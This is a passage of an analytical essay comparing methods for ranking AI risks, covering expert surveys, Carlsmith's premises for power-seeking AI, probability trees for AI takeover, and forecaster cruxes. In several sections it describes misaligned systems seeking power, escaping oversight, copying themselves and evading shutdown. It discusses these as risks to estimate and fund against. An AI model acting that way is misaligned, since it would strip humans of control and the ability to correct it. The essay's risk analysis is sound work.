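Inequality and unemployment is probably the clearest case of a domain that ranks high because of financial losses. It is one of the five that stay above 10% with mitigations, but it is hard to see how job losses would kill a million people by 2030. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was better off. Fraud and false information could also qualify mainly through financial losses. In the weapons and cyberattacks domain, cyberattacks could pass the financial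 threshold, and biological or nuclear weapons could pass the death threshold.

Power centralisation's rank depends less on financial losses, because the scale also counts a global collapse of democracy as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, so the scale could understate this risk. Each expert gave one set of probabilities per domain and did not have to specify the kind of harm, so nobody can recalculate the ranking without financial losses to see how much it depends on them.

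This also weakens one of the project's main policy arguments. The MIT AI Risk Initiative argues in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Saeri and colleagues cite dam safety guidelines as their examples. A dam failure is a sudden disaster in one place, and it isn't obvious that the same standard should apply to losses that build up across the world economy.

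### Harm compared with what?

Slattery (2026) announced the results online for the team in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*. In response, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes of harm instead of AI alone. Grilo suggested that if they would hardly change, AI might not have increased the risks, but only become associated with them because people were building it into almost everything.

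The survey can't settle this, because the experts did not estimate the chance of the same harms without AI. One expert raised a similar problem, asking whether "harm" meant the total or the difference from a world without AI. The example was a statistical estimate of kidney function that works worse for some patients, who may then miss out on a transplant. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance wouldn't cover.

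The answer could change where a funder spends money. Suppose the survey result is a 21% chance of catastrophic cyber losses with AI, which would be the same whether the chance without AI is 19% or 3%. If it is 19%, even perfect controls on AI would remove only two percentage points of the risk, and the money would probably be better spent on ordinary computer security. Controls on AI look much more valuable if it is 3%.

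### Who answered and where they disagreed

Of the experts whose region was known, 79% were in Europe or North America. Universities employed 45% of those who reported an employer, and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

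Experts rated only the domains they knew, so a different group rated each domain. Environmental harm was rated by 34 people and lack of transparency by 163. A difference in rank could therefore reflect differences between the groups, especially if people tend to specialise in the risks that worry them most. All 272 experts could choose environmental harm as a top concern, and it did not make the top five.

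The experts' typical severity scores were near "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, the worst level. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI welfare, which have no historical record to base an estimate on, than about domains with clear precedents, such as cybercrime. On misalignment, some experts doubted that AI systems could have goals of their own, while others expected systems capable of sustained attacks on infrastructure by 2030. Two of the three domains with the highest chance of catastrophe after mitigation are among the most disputed or have the fewest raters, so the estimates are a poor basis for ranking the domains precisely.

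Experts agreed more about vulnerability and responsibility at the extremes of the scale. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and most were on it. 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings met this standard, but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones did. They regard disagreement about vulnerability as mostly factual, so better evidence might resolve it. Disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values. For example, experts differed on how responsible a company that supplies computing power should be for what its customers do.

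The survey closed in November 2025, and AI has advanced rapidly since then, so the experts' estimates may already be out of date, possibly more in some domains than in others.

### Mitigation and tractability

Saeri and colleagues caution against reading the drop between the two scenarios as a measure of tractability. A larger drop may mean that experts thought a risk was easier to reduce, or that work on it was already under way. High estimates also have further to fall.

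Comparing percentage reductions solves part of the last problem. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities both fall by about 10 points, but that is 58% of the original figure for competitive dynamics and 44% for dangerous capabilities. False information falls by only 6 points, or 45%, and environmental harm falls by 29%. On this measure, competitive dynamics looks the most tractable of the seven domains in the table. One expert thought companies could do "very easy things" to reduce racing, such as forming a jointly owned insurer that would set minimum safety standards.

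Even the proportions aren't enough to decide what to fund, because nobody specified what the mitigations were or what they would cost. A policy that removed 29% of one risk for $10 million could be a better use of money than one that removed 58% of another for $10 billion. One expert also wondered whether people were simply subtracting a round number such as 5 or 10 points.

Saeri and colleagues say they ranked the risks by perceived danger and left out tractability. They did not ask which mitigations would work or what side effects those might have, and they recommend a separate Delphi study of possible measures. Their ranking is therefore comparable to the expected-loss column in the three-pathway example, and a funder would still need to estimate the benefit of spending.

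### When a stable ranking is not enough

A different project did test whether its ranking changed under other assumptions. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, used 816 annotations of past AI incidents, in which experts recorded the kind of harm and the group of people affected. They put nine groups in order of severity, from artists and content creators at 1 to the general public at 9. A category of harm gets a high score if it mostly affects groups near the top of that order. Their formula simplifies to:

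score = (average severity rank − 0.5) / 9

Political and economic harm came first, with a score of 0.85, and financial and business harm came last, with 0.51.

The order of the groups is a value judgement, and Vei and colleagues offer theirs only as an illustration. To test it, they swapped randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring groups once, twice or five times and recalculated the ranking of harms. They then compared the new ranking with the original using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If no items are tied, the formula is:

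ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items, and d is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings. Every correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.98, and Vei and colleagues concluded that the priorities were robust.

This test is fairly gentle because each swap moves two groups by only one place, which usually changes a category's average very little. Vei and colleagues also calculated each category's score under the most extreme possible orders, and the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The ranking is stable if people nearly agree about which groups matter most, but it could change completely if they don't.

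Rank correlation is also a poor guide to whether a decision would change. If the first and second of 24 risks swap places, the correlation is still 0.999, but a funder who can afford only one programme would move all the money to the new top risk. If the bottom ten reverse their order, the correlation falls to 0.86, but the funder's choice stays the same.

A ranking of risks can stay the same under every set of weights and still change when the facts change. Suppose risk A causes an average of 100 deaths and $10 billion in losses a year, and risk B causes 50 deaths and $5 billion. A ranks first however people weigh deaths against money. If a new AI system then makes B three times as likely, B's averages rise to 150 deaths and $15 billion, and B ranks first under every set of weights. Testing different weights would show a stable order both before and after the change.

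Vei and colleagues also randomly deleted up to 80% of the annotations, and the highest and lowest categories stayed in place. This suggests that they didn't need every annotation to get their result. But the experts made the annotations in spring 2024, so neither the full set nor a random sample of it can include attacks that only later AI systems made possible.

Saeri and colleagues' two scenarios are closer to a test of changed facts, because they vary what governments and companies do. This changes the ranking, with environmental harm rising and competitive dynamics falling. Neither scenario specifies how fast AI improves, so the survey does not show which risks would rank higher if progress were faster than the experts expected.

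## Probability trees for AI takeover and extinction

The experts in the MIT survey gave one set of probabilities for AI misalignment as a whole, so nobody can tell which part of the story each of them doubted. A probability tree divides a forecast into smaller questions and combines the answers by arithmetic. An analyst can then test how sensitive the forecast is to each answer.

### Carlsmith's six premises

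In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and accurately understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

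An existential catastrophe follows only if all six of his premises are true. The term means an event, such as extinction, that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Total if this probability were 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 5.8% |
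| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 6.4% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 5.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 6.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

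The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. The last column follows from a simple rule. If P is the total and p_i is the probability of premise i, then the rate at which P changes with p_i, holding the other premises fixed, is:

∂P/∂p_i = P / p_i

Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, an extra percentage point raises the total most when it is added to the least likely premise. It adds about 0.13 points to the total for a 40% premise, compared with 0.05 for the 95% premise. This order depends on measuring changes in percentage points, since changing any premise by a tenth of its value, such as from 40% to 44%, changes the total by a tenth.

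The rule also leaves out how uncertain each number is. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing this gives no new figures for the premises. The total would reach 10% if premise 3 alone rose from 40% to 78%, or if premises 3 and 5 each rose to 56%. A funder might respond to the first change with more research on how to build safe systems, and to the second partly with ways to contain unsafe ones, but the new total doesn't help it choose between these responses.

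Carlsmith acknowledges problems with long chains of premises. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They may also be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, in which case every added premise lowers the product. And a catastrophe could happen without all six premises, so the product is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The similar result is only weak reassurance because, as he says, he was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

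He did not compare ways of reducing the risk, but the chain can be used to do so. Suppose one programme would cut premise 3 by a tenth, to 36%, and another would cut premise 5 by a fifth, to 32%. The first would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points and the second by 1.0. AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that 65% now looks too low for premise 1. Setting it to 100% raises the total to 7.9% and the two reductions to 0.8 and 1.6 points. Both programmes then compare better with spending on biological defence, but the second still reduces the risk by twice as much as the first.

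Whether Premise 1 is true could therefore change which risk pathway a funder chooses, but not which of these two programmes it chooses, unless powerful systems arrive so early that one programme has no time to work.

### Sampling from a spread of opinions

In 2022 the Future Fund, another charitable funder, ran a contest for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI at 15% if someone builds one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The fund said that changing its estimate to 3%, for example, would lead to a major change of direction, so 3% worked much like a switching value.

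One entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) by a health economist, arrived at 1.6%. It surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but assumed AGI would be invented. An added stage excluded cases in which people deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task.

Multiplying the average answers for the six stages gave 18.7%. A second calculation used a method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord's study of why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each stage and multiplied the six answers, repeating this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher.

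A smaller example shows why low totals are so common. Suppose a chain has two stages, and at each stage half of the respondents say 10% and half say 90%. The four equally likely totals are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, because one low answer is enough to make the total low even when the other answer is high.

The average of those four totals is still 25%, the same as multiplying the average answers (50% × 50%). This always holds if the computer samples each stage independently, so sampling alone cannot explain the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. The fall came from averaging with the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 90% becomes 9 and 10% becomes 1/9. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product.

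In the small example, this method gives 50% for each stage but only 12.5% for the four totals. It heavily weights figures near 0% or 100%. In the survey, answers near 100% raised the averages at individual stages, and totals near zero then lowered the final average. The author calculated several alternatives in reply to readers.

| How the answers are combined | Geometric mean of odds | Simple average |
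|---|---|---|
| Average each stage, then multiply | 18.7% | 9.7% |
| Mix different people's answers, multiply, then average | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 2.3% | 17.3% |

One reader argued that a funder deciding what to do should use the simple average. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The overall chance is 25%, so a bet that wins $80 or loses $20 is worth taking. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, and a funder using it would refuse the bet. The objection is right if the funder believes the two possibilities are equally likely. The choice of average matters here because the geometric mean, 1.6%, is below the Future Fund's 3% threshold, while the simple average, 9.7%, is well above it. The author had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and replied that no average is a good substitute for the full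 spread.

Another reader objected to mixing different people's answers. If one person says 10% at all six stages and another says 99%, multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of only 2.6%. The author called this the strongest argument against the method, but thought that the rise without mixing, from 1.6% to 2.3%, was too small to invalidate it. The simple average rises much more, to 17.3%, close to the Future Fund's original estimate.

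Readers also questioned using a single chain, since AI might cause a catastrophe by several routes. One worried that unsure people tend to answer close to 50%, and six answers of 50% multiply to 1.6%. The author replied that Carlsmith's was the only suitable model in the literature, and that people who believe in many routes should publish their own models. Merging the six stages into four left the geometric mean largely unchanged, but this didn't test the effect of adding other routes.

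The essay also tries to identify which question a funder should research. The author compared the answers behind totals below 3% (the low-risk group) with those behind totals above 35% (the high-risk group). Low probabilities that alignment is hard were common in the low-risk group and almost absent from the high-risk group, while answers about incentives to build AGI hardly differed. In the summary and conclusion, the author therefore calls the difficulty of alignment the best early way to tell a low-risk world from a high-risk one. In the detailed interpretation, however, the most informative question is whether people could contain an AI that tried to take power. Self-described experts also differed most from the whole group on containment, putting the chance of failure at 75.9%, compared with 57.0% for the whole group.

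The author argues that funders should prepare separate strategies for low-risk and high-risk worlds, and spend more on finding out which one we are in. One of the replies to readers compares this to buying a house with a 10% yearly chance of an electrical fire. A builder then says the chance is 50% if a man called Smith did the wiring and about 1% otherwise. The buyer should find out who did it, because that determines whether to replace the wiring.

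The analogy is sound, but the survey doesn't show that AI risk has this form. The spread of its answers measures how much people disagree rather than how much a funder could learn. One reader imagined two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. The first thinks the outcome depends on a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks alignment is either very easy or very hard, but doesn't know which. Research could reduce only the second person's uncertainty, but the survey would record the same answer from both.

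### The AI Safety Camp tree

*We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tree that allows for several routes. The team built it at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and put it online for people to enter their own probabilities. Users can also choose the danger and the number of years the tree covers. Its four splits lead to five end branches.

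| End branch | Example |
|---|---|
| AI does not make the catastrophe more likely | A nuclear war in which AI plays no part |
| The danger comes from several AI systems | Rival systems compete with one another |
| One AI with no internal model of the catastrophe | A simple missile detector that controls nuclear retaliation |
| One AI that has such a model but doesn't expect the catastrophe | A well-meaning system makes a mistake |
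| One AI that expects the catastrophe | A misaligned system takes power |

The team had hardly considered mistakes by well-meaning systems before it drew the tree, but came to think they were much more likely. Listing routes has this benefit whatever probabilities people assign to them.

At each split, the tree uses the same formula:

P = w × q₁ + (1 − w) × q₂

Here w is the probability that the world is on the first branch, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances of catastrophe on the two branches. The site's sensitivity analysis calculates how fast the overall probability changes with each entry. For a single split, the results are:

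∂P/∂w = q₁ − q₂, ∂P/∂q₁ = w, ∂P/∂q₂ = 1 − w

In this tree, a branch's danger estimate has more effect the more likely the branch is, whereas in Carlsmith's chain the least likely premises have the most effect. The branches' relative probabilities matter only to the extent that some branches are more dangerous than others.

The site also compares two people, A and B, to find their cruxes, the questions whose answers would most reduce their disagreement. Other researchers have looked for cruxes by questioning forecasters directly. The site instead replaces one of A's entries with B's and records how far A's total moves towards B's, then does the reverse. In Herrington and colleagues' example, A puts the chance of catastrophe in the branch with several AI systems at 10%, and B puts it at 15%. Adopting B's figure would move A's total by 2.2 points, while adopting A's would move B's by 2.4. These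 results imply that A gives that branch a 44% probability and B gives it 48%.

Agreement on one question can also widen the overall gap. Suppose A and B give two branches equal weight. A puts the danger at 40% in the first branch and 10% in the second, for a total of 25%. B puts it at 20% and 15%, for a total of 17.5%. If A accepts B's 15% for the second branch, A's total rises to 27.5%, and the gap between them grows from 7.5 to 10 percentage points.

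Users who are unsure of an entry can give a range. In the "worst case" mode, the site treats the ends of each range as the lowest and highest possible values. In the "independent" mode, which the team generally recommends, it treats them as 10th and 90th percentiles and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It can then show how much the overall uncertainty would shrink if the user were more certain of one entry.

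Ranking inputs by how much their ranges move the total can give a different order from the sensitivity analysis. Suppose one branch has a 90% probability and a danger between 9% and 11%, while the other has a 10% probability and a danger between 10% and 50%. The total is nine times as sensitive to the danger in the more likely branch, but that danger's range moves the total by only 1.8 percentage points, compared with 4 for the other. The independent mode could understate the spread if one mistaken assumption affects several entries.

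Readers complained that the tree omits the questions they care about most. One listed the speed of takeoff (how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it), whether current alignment techniques will keep working, and whether governments will take extinction risk seriously. Another gave most weight to the difficulty of alignment and the chance of a strong treaty banning dangerous development. This reader thought the last two splits, about what the AI knows and expects, were irrelevant. The team replied that a structure meant for everyone will include parts that some people find meaningless and others find essential.

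The team wanted a structure that people with any worldview could accept, so it used only mathematical statements. The formula is correct however someone divides the possibilities, but not every division is useful. A user can account for takeoff speed by adjusting the numbers, but the sensitivity analysis then can't identify takeoff speed as important. Suppose that with a slow takeoff, the danger has a 30% chance of coming from one system, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% with one system and 5% with several. The total is 6.5%. If a fast takeoff changes those three numbers to 70%, 30% and 15%, the total is 25.5%. Changing only one number at a time would add 2, 6 and 7 percentage points, which sum to 15, but changing all three together adds 19.

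In *Are we locked into P(doom)*, a participant in the same project criticised an earlier version of the tree. "P(doom)" is a common name for the probability that AI destroys humanity. The participant objected that the tree had about a dozen entries on what AI systems can do but only two on the world around them. Another objection was that many entries were questions of definition, such as what counts as a goal, which a probability can't settle.

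The alternative multiplies the chance that dangerous conditions can change, the chance that AI can change them, and the chance of "lock-in", where conditions get worse faster than people can correct them. This draws attention to defences that help society recover from any kind of harm. But the participant dropped an earlier threshold for irrecoverable harm, so a mild problem could count as doom if it slowly outpaced efforts to fix it. Multiplying the three probabilities is also wrong unless they are independent or the estimates account for how they depend on each other.

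### When the probability stays the same but the choice changes

If both branches of a split are equally dangerous, q₁ − q₂ is zero, and changing w does not affect the total. A sensitivity analysis would therefore give the lowest rank to the question of which branch is real, even though it could still be the most important question for a funder.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tree has two equally likely branches, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe. On the first branch the AI expects the catastrophe, and on the second it causes one by mistake. One programme looks for hidden goals in AI systems and would halve the risk on the first branch. Another checks AI systems' plans for unforeseen harm and would halve the risk on the second. A funder that can afford only one programme lowers the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points whichever it picks. If it first learns which branch is real,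 it can pick the right programme and lower the risk by 5 points. The information is therefore worth a further 2.5-point reduction in risk, even though learning it leaves the forecast at 10%.

If checking plans would instead remove only a quarter of the danger from mistakes, the switching value for w, the chance of the branch where the AI expects the catastrophe, is one third. Looking for hidden goals is the better choice when w is above that value. Users can't find the switching value on the site, because it depends on what each defence would achieve.

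Learning which branch is real can also change the forecast without changing what the funder should do. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% on one branch and 2% on the other. A reliable shutdown system that halved the danger on both branches would be at least as good as either specialised programme, whichever branch was real, so at the same price the funder should buy it without waiting to find out.

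The crux comparison has a similar gap. If two people estimate the same total risk, there is no difference between their estimates for a crux to reduce. They could still want to spend the money on different defences, because one expects all the danger to come from a single AI and the other expects it from many.

### Different reasons for survival

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne connect their probabilities to choices more directly. They start from four ways humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years and ask what each would require.

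| Reason for survival | Main obstacle | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: extremely powerful AI is too hard to build | AI research has talent, money and rapid progress behind it | Work on less dramatic harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans it | Developers are racing and would all have to stop | Use accidents to build support for a ban |
| Alignment: its goals keep it from destroying humanity | People and AI may compete for resources and control | Fund alignment research and cooperate with AI systems, perhaps by giving them rights |
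| Oversight: people can detect and disable dangerous systems | Small chances of failure add up over thousands of years | Fund tools for monitoring and shutdown |

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If s₁ to s₄ are their chances of success, each supposing that the earlier ones have failed, then:

P(doom) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

If each of the four ways humanity could survive has a 50% chance of working, the chance that AI destroys humanity is 6.25%. That figure rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that at least 5% is a reasonable estimate, because a lower figure requires great confidence in some of the four.

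Another example is an "alignment fan", who gives the four reasons chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, for a P(doom) of 21.6%. Swapping the chances given to a ban and to alignment doesn't change P(doom). But someone with the swapped numbers has more reason than the alignment fan to work for a ban, although the best choice also depends on tractability.

The responses can also conflict. In one of their scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030, so nobody restricts AI development. In 2040, a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If a ban is the most likely way to survive, preventing accidents has a drawback, because it can make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues therefore suggest that people who expect a ban to save humanity may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident over licensing their systems in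 advance. They accept that this doesn't justify allowing any particular accident, which would do direct harm and might hardly affect the chance of a ban. People could also use near misses to argue for a ban.

In a footnote, they say that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be a better guide to decisions than the overall figure. Suppose all four chances are 50%, and a strict safety rule would raise the chance that oversight succeeds to 60%. By preventing accidents, the rule would also make a ban less likely. If the chance of a ban fell to 40%, P(doom) would still fall, from 6.25% to 6%. If it fell to 35%, P(doom) would rise to 6.5%. The rule lowers P(doom) only if the chance of a ban stays above 37.5%, so the choice depends on how strongly accidents lead governments to act. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents helped to greatly reduce the use of nuclear power in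 countries such as the United States, which is some evidence that the effect can be strong.

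## Forecasters who disagree about AI extinction risk, and the questions that would move them

Comparing two people's probability trees shows where their numbers differ, but not what evidence would change either person's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out by asking forecasters. In a tournament it ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate record in forecasting competitions, gave 0.38%. The institute offered money for persuasive arguments, but few people changed their minds. Two later studies looked for near-term events that would change forecasters' minds.

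### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study.

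Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median started at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that change came from events outside the discussions. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected.

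Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap, because each group could accurately summarise the other's main arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and the loss of half the population. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

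One sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity. The two groups' median estimates of the chance that AI would kill that many people before 2100 were 1% and 32%. For anyone who shares this sceptic's view, much of the disagreement is about the probability, not about what governments should do.

### What would move each group

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what their estimate of the risk would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated what each person's estimate of the risk should be if the event did not happen.

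| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
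| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Superforecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI deliberately sways a democratic election | 2% | 20% / 21% | 0.3% | 1.0% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row need not fit together as one person's would.

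For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because such a change would suggest surprising new evidence. These questions are a poor guide for a funder, who would learn that respected people had become more worried (the sceptics' question) or less worried (the concerned group's), but not which danger to spend money on.

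The groups' other top cruxes did not overlap. The concerned group cared most about progress on alignment, a war between major powers, and whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities. The sceptics cared more about lethal technology and AI systems that actually sought power, because they put little weight on theoretical arguments with many steps. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that settling one group's doubts would often do little to persuade the other.

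Six questions would not have moved the median person in either group. One was whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year, and another was whether the government would require tests before companies released AI systems. Poor wording may explain some of this. Several participants said that 4% growth would not be very surprising even without AI.

The sceptics' expected changes in their estimates were also bound to be small. A consistent forecaster's possible future estimates, weighted by likelihood, must average to the current one. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise that estimate to 1% or higher.

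### The best crux and the 22.7-point gap

The question most likely to bring the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. The organisers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant. For 49 of the 121 pairs, a version of this question would reduce disagreement more than any other question resolving by 2030.

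Rosenberg and colleagues describe the median pair under the aliases Blake, a sceptic, and Yael. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they did not, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points, almost entirely because Yael's estimate would fall.

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The organisers combined these with the geometric mean of odds to get 22.2%, and reported that the expected gap would fall to 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. That percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement. Weighting the two gaps directly gives 21.7, a fall of one point.

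Even this small fall in the expected gap depends on the compromise between their probabilities, which gives weight to Blake's lower figure. If Yael is right that the finding has a 31.5% chance, the expected gap stays at 22.7, because Yael's possible future estimates average to the current one and Blake hardly moves. The switching value is about 32%, above which the answer should be expected to widen the gap.

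### Informing a forecast and changing a decision

Both studies scored questions by what they call value of information, meaning how far the answer would be expected to change a forecast. If U is the catastrophe and c is the event in the question, the formula is:

score = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

P(U|c) is the chance of catastrophe if the event happens. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) explains the score as the improvement in accuracy a forecaster expects from learning the answer.

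Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if not, it will fall to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0080 for the rise and 0.0027 for the fall:

0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045

Alice's highest possible score is 0.217, which she would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The question is therefore worth 2.1% of that maximum, about as much as the concerned group's best questions.

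Dividing by the maximum matters when comparing the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic score partly because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But on the raw measure D, the move from 15% to 18% scores almost nine times as high. The smaller move scores higher only when each score is divided by that person's maximum.

Neither version includes a decision. Suppose Alice can fund a programme that would remove a tenth of the risk, and she values avoiding the catastrophe at 1,000 units. The programme is then worth 20 units at her current estimate, 28 if AI shows the abilities, and 15.7 if it doesn't. If it costs 10 units, she should fund it whatever she learns, so the answer is worth nothing to her. If it costs 18, funding it now gives her an expected net gain of 2. Waiting for the answer and funding it only if the abilities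 appear would raise that to 3.5 (a 35% chance of gaining 10), so the answer is worth 1.5. The question's score is 0.0045 at either cost.

A conditional forecast can also mislead someone choosing a policy. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants considered everything else that would be true in a world where an event happened, not only what the event would cause. Someone might think strict US rules would reduce the risk from AI, yet expect AI to be more dangerous in a world where those rules had passed, because frightening evidence could have prompted them. A government that treated this forecast as an estimate of the rules' effect would reject a policy that reduced the risk.

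### Interviews that produced 75 questions

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for the conditional trees study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. A conditional tree is a chain of events, each of which changes the probability of a final outcome. In interviews of about an hour, each person estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, then suggested an event that was at least 10% likely by an early date and would greatly change that estimate. They repeated this for later dates, assuming the earlier events had happened.

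The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of extinction risk. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten.

| Question | Source | Average share of maximum score |
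|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the main technique behind current AI | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI's project to align far more capable AI succeeds | Website | 0.28% |
| A computer passes a strict version of the Turing test | Website | 0.27% |

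Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions resolving from 2050 to 2070, the ratio was 11, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that interviews can improve on popular questions, but those are easy to improve on because people on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them and aren't trying to predict extinction. The evidence is also limited because eight people made these judgements very quickly, with some forecasts taking under a minute. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put four of the most informative indicators online so that a larger group could forecast them.

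The most informative question, whether AI has caused large-scale deaths, gives governments little warning. By the time the answer is yes, it is too late to prevent the first disaster, and there may be little time to prepare for the next. A less informative event that came years earlier could be more useful to them.

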